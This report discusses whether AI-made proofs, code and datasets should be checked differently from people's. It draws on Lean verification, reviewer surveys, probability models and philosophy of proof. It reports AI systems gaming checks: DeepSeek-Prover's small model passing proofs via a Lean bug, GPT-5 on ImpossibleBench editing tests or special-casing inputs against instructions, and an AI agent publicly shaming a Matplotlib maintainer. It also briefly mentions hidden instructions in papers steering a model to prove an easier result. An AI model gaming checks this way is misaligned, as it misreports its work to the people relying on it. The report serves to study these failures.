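# Should the Source of a Proof, Program or Dataset Change How Much It Is Checked?

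## What does it mean to check a piece of work according to its source?

Mathematicians, programmers and scientists do not usually take each other's work on trust alone. Referees read a proof before a journal prints it, and a change to a program must pass automatic tests and a colleague's review. These procedures developed around work made by people, but AI systems now produce much of this work, and in far larger amounts. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years for some 500,000 lines. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic generated 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People who receive such work have to decide whether to check it differently from a person's work, even when it has already passed a check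 they would normally rely on.

In February 2026 an AI agent with the username crabby-rathbun sent a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Benchmarks suggested a speed gain of roughly 36%, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the project, rejected the change. If a colleague who had worked on Matplotlib for years had sent the same lines, passing the same tests, should Shambaugh have done anything different? The code would behave the same way, but the colleague has a record of earlier changes, can explain why this one is safe, and will probably still be around when something breaks.

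In this report, an artifact is a finished proof, program, code change or dataset that someone hands over for acceptance. Its provenance, or source, is who or what made it and by what process. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an artifact against a specification, which is a statement of what the artifact should prove or do. A false pass occurs when a check accepts a faulty artifact.

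A false pass can happen because the check overlooks a mistake or because the artifact meets a specification that is itself wrong. The blog post *Automation and Validation* describes aircraft collision-avoidance software with a formal guarantee. The guarantee held if two objects flew at an exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, but aircraft in danger of colliding don't fly that way.

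### Three kinds of check

The strictest check in common use is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians most often use Lean. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), explains that Lean treats each proposition as a type, roughly a category of object, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. A person, an automatic search procedure or an AI system builds the object. Then a small program, the kernel, checks that the object has the claimed type. Lean's main kernel is about 8,000 lines long, and it should reject a bad proof however unreliable everything outside it is.

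This check catches a skipped case or a misapplied lemma however long the proof is, but it does not catch a theorem that is stated wrongly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a, b, c, n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

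A misleading statement that has a proof is worse than one that nobody can prove. Lean's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists, so Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, contains a lemma giving the derivative of $x^p$ as $p\,x^{p-1}$ with no conditions. The lemma is formally correct, but anyone who reads it as the textbook rule will go wrong at $x = 0$ with $p = 1/2$, where the curve has no derivative.

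Sometimes the formal theorem is different from the paper's. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). Kernels also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records a fix for one that a malicious program could have used to get any theorem accepted. Still, *Automation and Validation* is probably right that people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to get the software to accept a false proof.

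Software projects mostly rely on a looser check, a test suite plus code review. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It finds failures only on inputs that somebody thought to include or that a generator produced. Amazon's engineers wrote a Lean model of Cedar, their language for deciding who may access what, and Freer and Subramanian report that the model exposed four bugs that testing had missed.

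Code review covers some of what tests leave out. The author submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and reviewers ask whether it is needed and whether it fits the rest of the program. A maintainer then decides whether to accept the change, and looks after the code if it is accepted. Reviewers don't have time to work through every path in the code, so they fill the gaps with what they know about the author, as they did before AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. For human-written pull requests, 77.9% said that the author's track record influences their initial trust, and 72.5% said the same of the author's familiarity with that part of the program.

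A journal editor asks a few expert referees whether a paper is right, new and worth publishing. A good referee notices a result that contradicts known work, or a method that cannot answer the question. But referees do not normally repeat an experiment or collect the data again, so they usually miss a realistic made-up measurement. They also find long proofs hard to check, particularly those with heavy case analysis or numerical computation.

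Attaching Lean code to the paper helps less than one might hope. In a reply to Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, the mathematician Timothy Chow thought that the average referee would find it very hard to check that the Lean theorem is the same as the paper's, even with a cooperative author. Another participant, Elliot Glazer, suspected that the best advice for such a referee was to consult a Lean expert.

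### Four things a source might change

Someone who says that AI-generated work should be treated differently could mean that reviewers should decline to look at it, check it more thoroughly, look for different faults, or insist on knowing who will be responsible for it later. A reason for one of these proposals often doesn't support another.

The Matplotlib case was about whether to look at all. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons for closing the request. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers. And the maintainers had set this particular task aside for beginners: Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up and running the benchmarks than making the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. Neither reason has anything to do with whether the code worked. (By the same logic, the colleague of many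 years might also have met a polite refusal.)

The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth accepting from anyone. A commenter under the post objected that they could have rejected the request on those grounds without bringing in the submitter's identity. That is a fair point about judging code, but it doesn't address the policy, which exists so that volunteers don't have to do the judging.

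In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61.1% of respondents said they require more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human-authored ones, 27.6% said about the same and 11.3% said less. When part of a change is probably fine but they cannot verify it in time, 43.9% said they would block AI work until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for human work. These are self-reports and may not match what reviewers do.

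The same survey suggests that the kind of checking changes more than the amount. For difficult logic, respondents used about as many methods on AI work as on human work (an average of 2.90, against 3.03). 52.6% said they sometimes trust a human author's reasoning, while only 15.0% would trust AI output because the tests pass. More respondents ran or inspected the tests for AI work than for human work (65.0% against 52.1%), and more rewrote part of the logic themselves to see whether it matched (20.5% against 11.1%).

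The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* similarly separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with the malicious ones. Freer and Subramanian note that a language model may look for any workaround that gets its code to compile, whether or not the result is sound, so the worry isn't necessarily deceit.

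Some reviewers also consider who is responsible for the work. Among respondents, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of an AI-authored pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. A perfect check would not remove this concern, because correct code still needs someone to adapt it when the software around it changes.

Some disagreements shrink once we make these distinctions. Freer and Subramanian write that "the kernel's acceptance is the only standard that matters", whoever or whatever found the proof, while Buzzard warns in Xena that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone believes the claims made for it. But Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes also call human review of definitions and statements essential and recommend extra tools against malicious submissions, and Buzzard's first test is whether the Lean statement matches the one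 in the paper. They would probably check the same AI-made proof in much the same way. They might still disagree about whether a trusted human's Lean code may skip some of those tests.

### The two positions

A source-neutral rule gives every artifact the same checking, whoever or whatever made it. The best case for it starts from the fact that a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author. If a check is good enough, knowing the source adds nothing. If it is too weak, it will also miss mistakes made by colleagues, so everyone's work needs a better check. Relying on the source also lets bad work through when its author has a good reputation.

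Events on 20 November 2026 seem to bear this out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil had also posted a 940-page draft proof on the 20th, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. A reader who judged the two proofs by source alone would have backed the wrong one. But the proofs went through very different checks,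 so the episode is stronger evidence for machine checking than for ignoring who the author is.

A source-sensitive rule varies the amount or kind of checking according to the source. Its defenders point out that hardly anyone checks everything. A reviewer reads some of the lines closely and assumes that the rest are of similar quality, based on what the reviewer knows about how the work was produced. Tidy code is weaker evidence than it used to be that its author understood the problem. Among the 158 respondents to Rahman and colleagues who found AI-authored requests harder to approve, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. On this view, a uniform rule is either strict enough for the worst source, which wastes effort on all the others, or too lax for some of the work. Whether the source still carries information after the work has passed a strong check is a question about probabilities.

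### How much of it did the AI make?

Work can be AI-made to different degrees, though both positions treat "AI-made" as a yes-or-no property. At one end, a programmer reads a line suggested by an AI system and accepts it. Further along, mathematicians prove something themselves and have an AI system translate the proof into Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) recommends this to anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Further still, AI systems make large contributions to projects that people have planned. In February 2026, for example, the team that formalised the sphere-packing theorem in eight dimensions merged an AI-generated pull request of more than 50,000 lines.

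Alpöge's proof is near the far end, and it shows that human involvement in a work does not guarantee that people have read it. He guided Claude for months but published no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his own machine checks by 21 November. On 22 November, his guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft written with three AI systems, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. When Shambaugh wrote his account of the Matplotlib agent, nobody had claimed to own the agent, and he could not even tell how much a person had steered it.

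Rahman and colleagues classify pull requests by who makes the main decisions. They count a pull request as human-authored if a person stays in charge, even with AI tools, and as AI-authored if an AI system produced a substantial part of it. Reviewers can rarely tell whether a person or an AI wrote a given line. They guess from the description, the tests and how the contributor behaves, so in practice they respond to the source they believe the work has.

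## If the work has passed its check, can its source still tell us anything?

Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the usual reason for thinking it a mistake. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it. Likewise, a program that sorts lists correctly does so no matter who wrote it.

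But the source is irrelevant only if we have better evidence. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) discusses an argument that opposes smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The argument fails because we have overwhelming evidence, independent of the Nazis, that smoking is harmful. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) makes a similar point about the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since confirmed the structure, so the dream no longer counts against it. Yudkowsky thinks we do need to consider the source when we lack such evidence.

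Klement adds that an unreliable source is not necessarily one that is usually wrong. A magic eight-ball gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so learning that a belief came from one is no evidence that the belief is false. This point holds well for theorems, since a hopeless proof of a conjecture doesn't make the conjecture less likely. It holds less well for artifacts, because a long program can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, so a haphazard process will nearly always produce a faulty one.

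### When an argument screens off its author

How much is an expert's word worth once we have the expert's whole argument? Very little, according to Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), provided that we can follow the argument. The title uses a term from probability theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* explains, C screens A off from B when A and B are conditionally independent given C:

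$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

Once we know C, learning B doesn't change the probability of A. Yudkowsky's example is a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it is on. If we know only that it is night, the probability that the sidewalk is slippery is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the probability is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it.

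*Screening Off Evidence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies this to experts. A claim's truth gives rise to arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. Their belief is evidence only for someone who hasn't seen the arguments.

This requires a reader who has everything that persuaded the expert and can judge all of it. Yudkowsky concedes that this never quite happens. A better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuitions that need thirty years to develop. A reader who can't follow the argument at all may do best to defer to the expert, even after seeing the evidence. (That rule has troubles of its own: *A puzzle about experts, evidential screening-off and conditionalization* shows that treating an expert's opinion as screening off the evidence sometimes leads to very unintuitive conclusions.)

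Someone deciding whether to accept an artifact usually has a verdict rather than a full argument. They may know that the kernel accepted the proof, the tests passed, or the referee found no mistake. The source affects whether the work is sound, which in turn affects the verdict. The verdict is therefore at the end of the causal chain, whereas the argument in Yudkowsky's case is in the middle. If the verdict is sometimes wrong, the source is generally still evidence of whether the work is sound, and how much it matters depends on how often the verdict is wrong.

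### The chance that accepted work is faulty

Let $b$ be a source's base rate, the share of its work that is faulty before any check. Let $f$ be the chance that a faulty piece passes the check, and $g$ the chance that a sound piece passes. Of everything the source submits, a share $b f$ is faulty and passes, and a share $(1-b)g$ is sound and passes. The chance that a piece is faulty, given that it passed, is therefore

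$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{b f}{b f + (1-b)\,g}$$

Suppose that the check never rejects sound work, so that $g = 1$. Here are four cases with illustrative numbers:

| Base rate of faults, $b$ | Chance that faulty work passes, $f$ | Chance that passed work is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 9% |
| 0.5 | one in a million | about one in a million |

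In the top two rows, two sources face the same check, and work that passes is about nine times as likely to be faulty if it came from the worse source. Reviewers who trust a colleague's track record are in effect estimating $b$, which still matters after the tests have passed.

The source also affects $f$, as the third row shows. Checks catch some kinds of fault better than others. If programmers wrote a test suite to catch the mistakes they typically make, it may catch 99% of the faults in their colleagues' code but only 90% of those in an AI system's code. A source that keeps submitting attempts until one passes can also raise $f$.

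With the strong check in the bottom row, the source hardly matters. If $b$ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the chance of a fault would fall from about one in a million to about one in nine million. The worse source is still nine times as risky, but both risks are small enough to ignore. The source would make no difference at all only if $f$ were zero. Even if 99% of a source's work were faulty, only about one accepted piece in 10,000 would be. So a strong enough check lets us accept work from a source we know almost nothing about, as long as $f$ is that small for that source's faults.

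The value of $g$ matters too. If the check in the second row rejected 90% of sound work, the chance that a passed piece is faulty would rise from 1% to about 9%, because just as many faulty pieces would pass but far fewer sound ones would.

This depends on what we count as a fault. A proof assistant's kernel may have a tiny $f$ for invalid steps, but it still accepts a valid proof whose formal statement is not the theorem the reader has in mind. For that kind of fault $f$ is 1, and with $g = 1$ the formula gives back $b$, so we learn nothing from the pass. A reader who assumed that the Lean code with OpenAI's papers always stated the main theorem would have been wrong about 13% of the time, and a better kernel would not have helped. Such a reader has to rely on what they know about the source or read the statement.

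### What mathematicians want from a proof

Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about whether a proof can be judged apart from its author long before language models could write proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked the idea that formal proofs could make people confident in software. They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Its discoverer explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If referees like it, other people restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their work. "The proof by itself is nothing", they wrote, until it has gone through all this. In terms of the formula, each stage is another check, and a mistake remains only if it goes undetected at every one.

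They also warned that a good source gives limited protection, since the theorems that mathematicians discredit are seldom the work of crackpots. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw, and in 1945 *Time* magazine announced Rademacher's mistaken solution of the Riemann hypothesis. These cases show that $b$ is not zero for excellent mathematicians, but not that crackpots are as reliable, since few people bother to refute a crackpot's proof.

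Experts can miss an error in a proof even when they badly want to find one. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group produced another proof that supported the American result.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that formal verifications of software could never go through the social process that tests mathematical proofs, because nobody would read them. They predicted that if anyone built an automatic verifier, its message about a real program would never be "VERIFIED". Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with excellent observations but thinks it drew the wrong conclusions about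 verification. Forty years later, in *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) was still answering the charge that the paper had overreached. Contrary to the prediction, researchers have since used proof assistants to verify real programs, including CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

Two of their other points have lasted. No verifier can check the step from what people want a program to do, which is informal, to the program itself, which is formal. And a match between a program and its specification is weaker evidence if someone adjusted one to fit the other after a failure. The second point applies directly when a single AI system writes both.

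A proof too long to read raises a different worry. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to work through a huge number of cases. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg recount the objection that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised soon afterwards, in 1979: no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, and probably none ever would. He thought a real proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in and verify it as a whole. In his view, Appel and Haken's work was partly an experiment, with a computer as the apparatus.

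Requiring that a person be able to survey the whole proof would also exclude much human work. Detlefsen and Luker replied in 1980 that proofs done by hand also depend on the empirical assumption that somebody calculated correctly. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to around 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians, and no one person has followed all of it. Even the people who worked on it expect it to contain errors, though they believe experts could fix them. Most mathematicians accept both this theorem and the four-colour theorem. A surveyability requirement therefore counts against long proofs, whether people or computers produced them.

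Don Fallis argues in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002) that if mathematicians just want to be sure enough, their practice makes little sense. He asks why they use only deductive proofs to establish a result, when a probabilistic proof can be more reliable than many of the long deductive ones they accept. His main example is the Miller–Rabin test for whether a number $n$ is prime. If $n$ is not prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses, meaning that a quick calculation with any one of them proves that $n$ is not prime. If $n$ is prime, it has no witnesses. The tester picks $k$ smaller numbers at random and declares $n$ prime if none is a witness.

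Every prime passes this test, so $g = 1$. A number that is not prime passes $k$ picks with probability at most $1/4^k$, so $f$ is below one in a million after ten picks, as in the bottom row of the table. Mathematicians still won't publish a pass as a proof that the number is prime.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, thinks the missing property is transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without needing to know how the author produced them. An ordinary deductive proof meets this standard even if it skips some routine steps, because the expert can fill them in.

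The source of a Miller–Rabin argument can still matter after every line has passed. Suppose an author argues that $n$ is prime by printing 100 numbers and showing that none of them is a witness against $n$. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a non-prime $n$ may be non-witnesses, so an author who wanted to cheat could often collect 100 of them. The list should convince a reader only if the author chose it at random, and nothing on the page can show that. An honest author and a cheat could hand over the same 100 numbers with the same correct calculations, and the reader should believe only the honest one.

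Easwaran points out that even if everyone agreed in advance on a standard list of "random" numbers, such as the digits of π, an author who is free to choose which number to test could search for one that the list happens to favour. Readers could rerun the test with their own random numbers, but he says they would then have a different argument from the author's.

Against Easwaran, Jackson (2009) argues in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that random arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition. Fallis (2011), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, grants that the goals of the mathematical community matter, but denies that transferability explains why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Easwaran claims only to describe what mathematicians do, and leaves open whether they should do it.

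Still, transferability seems to describe correctly when the source stops mattering. A competent reader who works through a transferable proof doesn't need to trust its author, though that reader may still slip, and many readers check only certain steps. Easwaran treats computer proofs as a borderline case. Anyone can run the program again, get the same steps and inspect any part of the reasoning, but nobody is convinced by going through all of it. A long Lean proof is in much the same position, and its readers have to trust Lean but not whoever made the proof.

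### Can a language model's proof justify a theorem?

Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs by language models can never give properly mathematical justification, even when a person or a proof assistant has checked them. Many of their examples of bad mathematics come from older models such as GPT-4, but their argument doesn't depend on these examples, since they are willing to suppose that a future model gets every test question right.

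Even then, they say, the model has learned from finitely many examples, which fit more than one rule. They borrow a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who took the problem from Wittgenstein. "Quus" is an operation that agrees with addition until the total exceeds some number larger than anyone has yet used, and then gives different answers. No test so far could distinguish a model that has learned addition from one that has learned quus. Or a model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. However good its record, a model might depart from what mathematicians mean in its next proof.

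The same worry could be raised about human mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such departures to be rare and easy to correct. Language models lack this common ground with us, and they already fail in strange ways. Tanswell and Berg therefore present the worry as a practical one about this technology and don't extend it to all mathematical knowledge.

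If they are right, we can't be sure of $b$ for a language model, and that is a good reason not to believe its proofs unread. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a proof that someone has read. A reader who reaches line 1,389 with ordinary addition in mind will see that 2 + 2 is not 5. If the whole text is correct when we read it with our own concepts, it is a correct proof, whatever pattern the model followed in writing it. Tanswell and Berg partly accept this, saying it would seem reasonable that "a proof is a proof" if people could check it as they check traditional ones.

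So their argument depends mostly on the claim that people can't. They take the term "reverse centaur" from the writer Cory Doctorow. In a centaur, a person does the thinking with a machine's help, while in a reverse centaur the machine makes the decisions and the person watches for its errors, which people do badly when errors are rare. Mathematicians have also learned to read each other's proofs selectively. They often look at the overall idea and go quickly over the routine parts, where no competent colleague would make a mistake. A language model might make a mistake anywhere, including in those routine parts, and still sound authoritative.

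This amounts to saying that $f$ is higher when people read AI-made proofs, which may well be true. But this is a claim about how people read, and Tanswell and Berg cite mixed evidence on that. Interviews and surveys suggest that mathematicians skim for the main idea, while some eye-tracking studies suggest that they read line by line. Tanswell and Berg also admit that their general claim about how badly people detect errors is too broad to test directly. If the claim is right, it supports reading AI-made proofs more slowly and focusing on different parts of them, but it doesn't show that a careful reader gets an inferior kind of knowledge.

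It seems plausible that checking gets harder as models improve, because readers relax when errors become rare, but this doesn't necessarily make accepted proofs worse. Suppose half of a model's proofs are faulty and readers miss a tenth of the faults. About 9% of accepted proofs are then faulty. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time and its less attentive readers miss half of the faults, the figure falls to about 0.5%. Even if they missed every fault, it would be 1%, so anyone relying on the proofs would still be better off, although the readers would be contributing less.

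Could a proof assistant do the reading instead? The computer scientist Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, thinks that a model's unreliability doesn't matter if it generates a formal proof of a theorem that people have already stated, because the kernel checks the result. Tanswell and Berg's reply is about a different set-up, in which a language model translates an ordinary proof into formal language and the proof assistant checks the translation. If the proof assistant rejects the translation, the original proof may still be valid, since the model can easily introduce errors. If it accepts the translation, the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. An author might even hide an instruction in the paper that tells the model to prove an easier result.

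These are real risks when nobody looks at the formal statement. Ringer's set-up largely avoids them because people settle the statement first. The formal proof then doesn't have to be a faithful translation, as long as it proves that statement without extra assumptions. Tanswell and Berg object that somebody would have to check the formal output, which makes that person a reverse centaur again. But that person only has to check the statement, its definitions and the list of assumptions, which can be hard to get right but are usually far shorter than the proof.

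The remaining dispute is over the word "mathematical". Tanswell and Berg grant that we could be almost completely certain of a model's result, but say this would be the certainty of a Miller–Rabin test, not of a proof. That is fair for an unread proof, but if a kernel has accepted a proof that nobody has read, it depends on what a proof is for. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do its job, because mathematicians want understanding, and they get much of it from working out definitions and methods on the way to a proof. On that view, a flawless machine-made proof that teaches nobody anything has little value. That may be a good reason for a journal to reject it, but it is not a reason to suspect a mistake. If the objection is that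 nobody has understood the whole argument, it applies more to the classification of finite simple groups than to a one-page proof by a language model that an expert has read and understood.

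## Does searching until something passes make the pass worth less?

When a source submits one proof, the check has one chance to go wrong. An AI system can make 10,000 attempts at the same theorem and hand over the one that passed, and that proof may contain no sign of the other 9,999.

How much the extra attempts matter depends on how the system produces them. In honest error, a mathematician writes a single proof in good faith and makes a mistake. The mistake has nothing to do with the check, so it gets through only by luck. In blind selection, a system makes many attempts, learns nothing from the verdicts and keeps whatever passes. Each faulty attempt is still unlikely to pass, but there are far more of them. In a learning search, the verdicts on earlier attempts shape the later ones, so a trick that works once becomes more common and faulty attempts become more likely to pass.

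### What a pass is worth after 1,000 tries

Suppose a theorem is as likely to be true as false. Each attempt at a proof has a chance $q = 0.01$ of being valid if the theorem is true, and no chance if it is false. Valid proofs always pass the check, invalid ones pass with chance $f = 0.001$, and the attempts are independent.

A single attempt then passes with chance $q + (1-q)f = 0.01099$ if the theorem is true and $0.001$ if it is false. After one attempt and one pass, the chance that the theorem is true is

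$$\frac{0.01099}{0.01099 + 0.001} \approx 92\%$$

(The chance that the proof itself is valid is lower, about 83%, because an invalid proof of a true theorem can also pass.)

Now suppose that we hear only that something passed within $N$ attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is $(1-q)^N(1-f)^N$ if the theorem is true and $(1-f)^N$ if it is false, so

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{something passed}) = \frac{1-(1-q)^N(1-f)^N}{\left[1-(1-q)^N(1-f)^N\right] + \left[1-(1-f)^N\right]}$$

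| Attempts, $N$ | Chance that something passes if the theorem is true | Chance that something passes if it is false | Chance that the theorem is true, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 100 | 67% | 9.5% | 88% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

With 10,000 attempts, something will almost certainly pass whether or not the theorem is true, so a pass barely changes how likely the theorem is to be true. With a stricter check, a pass remains useful evidence after more attempts. If $f$ were one in a million, a pass within 10,000 attempts would still leave the theorem 99% likely, and it would take about a million attempts to bring that down to 61%.

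The search still produces evidence about whether the theorem is true, but the reader hasn't been given it. In 1,000 attempts, a true theorem produces about 11 passes on average and a false one produces about 1. If we learn that 11 attempts passed, we can be almost certain that the theorem is true. If exactly one passed, the chance that it is true falls to about 0.05%, because a true theorem would nearly always have produced more. If the system stops at its first pass, each earlier failure lowers the odds that the theorem is true by 1%, and a first pass on about the 240th attempt leaves those odds even.

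Often we already know that the theorem is true, for example because it comes from a competition or has a published proof. Then the question is only whether this proof is any good. The chance that the first accepted proof is faulty is

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{q + (1-q)f} = \frac{0.00099}{0.01099} \approx 9\%$$

This is the formula for a single submission with a base rate of 99%, and $N$ doesn't appear in it. A longer search makes it more likely that some attempt passes, but the first pass has the same 9% chance of being false whenever it comes. That chance depends on how large $f$ is compared with $q$. For a much harder theorem with $q = 0.0001$, 91% of first accepted proofs would be faulty. A long search for a proof of a known theorem is therefore a bad sign mainly because it suggests that the theorem was hard for that system.

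All this assumes that $f$ stays fixed. If a search that learns raises $f$ from 0.001 to 0.1 without changing $q$, a pass on the next attempt leaves an uncertain theorem only 52% likely to be true. The author could still truthfully say that the proof passed the first time, because the searching happened during training.

So someone who reports a result found by search should say how many attempts the system made, how many passed, and whether the system learned from the verdicts, including in training. A second check that played no part in the search also helps. In the earlier example, the theorem had a 61% chance of being true after a proof passed within 1,000 attempts. If that proof then passes another check that is just as strict but has unrelated weaknesses, the chance rises to about 99.9%. The second check helps less if the search uses its verdicts.

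### The bug in DeepSeek's proofs

Developers train many AI provers by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more common. The reward usually depends on whether a proof checker accepts the proof. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of the proof-checking tool SafeVerify, warns that a model that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker. Training will then reinforce proofs that exploit the flaw just as it reinforces correct ones.

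Something like this seems to have happened at the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes Lean proofs, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its results came from sampling many attempts at each problem. On miniF2F, a set of competition and school problems, the large version solved 61.9% of the test problems with one attempt each and 88.9% with up to 8,192 attempts. On PutnamBench, which has 658 problems from an American undergraduate competition, it solved 49. The small version solved 13 that the large one had not. The paper presented this as a skill the small model had discovered, and noted that the small model's proofs often used facts about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets.

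The next day, reader Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, that both example proofs in the appendix seemed to prove nothing of substance. Each relied on a Lean command for suggesting a next step, and the command had found no step that completed the proof. Other users found the same problem in one of the published miniF2F solutions.

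Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains how the three got through. DeepSeek used an old version of Lean with a bug outside the kernel. When the failed command appeared together with certain expressions, such as those about cardinals, Lean didn't warn about the gap and never passed the theorem to the kernel. DeepSeek apparently treated the absence of errors or warnings as success. The kernel made no mistake, so the relevant $f$ is that of DeepSeek's whole procedure for accepting proofs.

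The damage to the main results was small. George Tsoukalas, who helps run PutnamBench, rechecked the large model's 49 proofs with SafeVerify, and all of them passed. Two had formal statements that were much easier than the intended problems, which brought the score to 47 of 657, still a record by a wide margin at the time. *ProofGate*, a later audit of 635 released proofs by DeepSeek's model and a rival called Kimina-Prover, found no hidden gaps. (DeepSeek had removed the faulty miniF2F proof by then.)

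In its revised paper, published in summer 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and said that the large model's outputs did not show this behaviour. However, GasStationManager noticed that the revision also lowered the large model's miniF2F score by one problem, which suggests that the large model wrote the faulty proof there.

It is unclear whether this was blind selection or a learning search. With thousands of attempts per problem, a false pass could occur by luck, without any learning. But the small model's faulty proofs shared an unusual combination of ingredients, and Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version, had not seen the command in any of that version's proofs. That suggests that training made the trick more common. However, only one of the 439 published miniF2F solutions used the trick, even though it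 could apparently get almost anything accepted. If the model was learning to exploit the bug, it had made little progress.

### Reward hacking on coding tests

Programs usually face weaker checks than Lean proofs, and researchers have found much more reward hacking in programs. Reward hacking means passing the test for a task without doing the intended task.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models produce false passes by changing the tests in two standard sets of coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass had to be false. On tasks drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong result,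 it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

In the same experiment, letting models resubmit on the software-project tasks after seeing which tests had failed raised their average success on the original, solvable versions from 80% to 83%, and raised cheating on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%. So most of the cheating didn't depend on repeated feedback from the tests, although the models may well have picked up the habit in training.

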